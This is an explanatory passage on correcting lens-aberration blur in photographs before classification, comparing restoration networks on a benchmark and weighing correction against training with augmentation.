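Neural networks learn the correction from pairs of blurred and sharp pictures, and can fill such gaps with detail typical of photographs. In their 2026 benchmark, Qian and colleagues tested 24 methods on photographs blurred with the 120 test lenses, none of which had been used to train the networks. The table shows five of the methods. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look, and lower scores are better. The times are for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

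| Method | Approach | PSNR | LPIPS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener filter | Formula with known PSF | 19.6 dB | 0.448 | 0.2 ms |
| PART | Network that receives the PSF | 28.1 dB | 0.228 | 79 ms |
| NAFNet | Network trained to match the sharp picture | 27.8 dB | 0.211 | 0.6 ms |
| FeMaSR | Network with a stored dictionary of image details | 26.9 dB | 0.136 | 19 ms |
| DiffBIR | Diffusion model | 27.7 dB | 0.196 | 3,168 ms |

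Learned correction clearly worked better than the Wiener filter on unfamiliar simulated lenses. The paper's table has no row for uncorrected pictures, so it does not show how much correction improved them. All methods did worse as the aberrations became more severe, but the severity of chromatic aberration (colour separation) had no clear effect on the quality of the correction. This result does not show whether chromatic aberration harms a classifier.

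The lens that took a picture is often unknown. Qian and colleagues (2025) found in one comparison that this made little difference. A network without the lens's point spread function (PSF) scored 28.46 dB, and one with the exact PSF scored 28.73 dB. A network that first estimated the PSF scored lower than both, at 28.25 dB. Their own method therefore learns a limited dictionary of blur patterns and picks the nearest entries for each picture. They report that, without retraining, it gives better results than earlier methods on new lenses, including real ones.

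Correction can introduce its own artefacts. Qian and colleagues found that DiffBIR ranked higher as blur became more severe, because it generates plausible structures, but that its noise also became more noticeable. Those structures may be wrong in ways that mislead a classifier. If blur has erased the markings that distinguish two species of bird, a restoration network may draw those of the more common species, and the classifier would then misidentify the rarer bird with high confidence. This is an inference, because the benchmark measures image quality, not recognition. Restored images may also be of a kind missing from the classifier's training data.

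### Correction or augmentation

A correction program followed by a classifier is itself a classifier of blurred pictures, so in principle a single network trained on blurred pictures could do everything the pair can do. The practical advantages of a separate correction program are that it can be trained without class labels, it can serve many classifiers, and people can look at the corrected pictures. It also suits a developer who cannot retrain the classifier, for instance because another company supplies it.

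Augmentation does not slow the network down in use, and it does not require reconstructing lost detail, because the network only has to recognise what is left. It does require retraining, and some of the networks in Müller and colleagues' experiments scored about 2 points lower on clean pictures when trained with it.

Image-quality scores are not enough to determine which method works better for a classifier. PART has the best PSNR in the table and FeMaSR has the best LPIPS, and either might be the better choice. Lee and colleagues' supplement includes experiments on other vision tasks, but the scores quoted here for their method also measure image quality.

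A fair comparison would use the same lenses and test photographs for an ordinary classifier, the same classifier given corrected photographs, a classifier trained with augmentation, and a classifier fine-tuned on corrected photographs. The last would show how much of any remaining loss of accuracy comes from unfamiliar restoration artefacts. The developer should also run the correction on sharp photographs and count the answers that change from right to wrong, because the program would correct every picture, even from a camera with a good lens.
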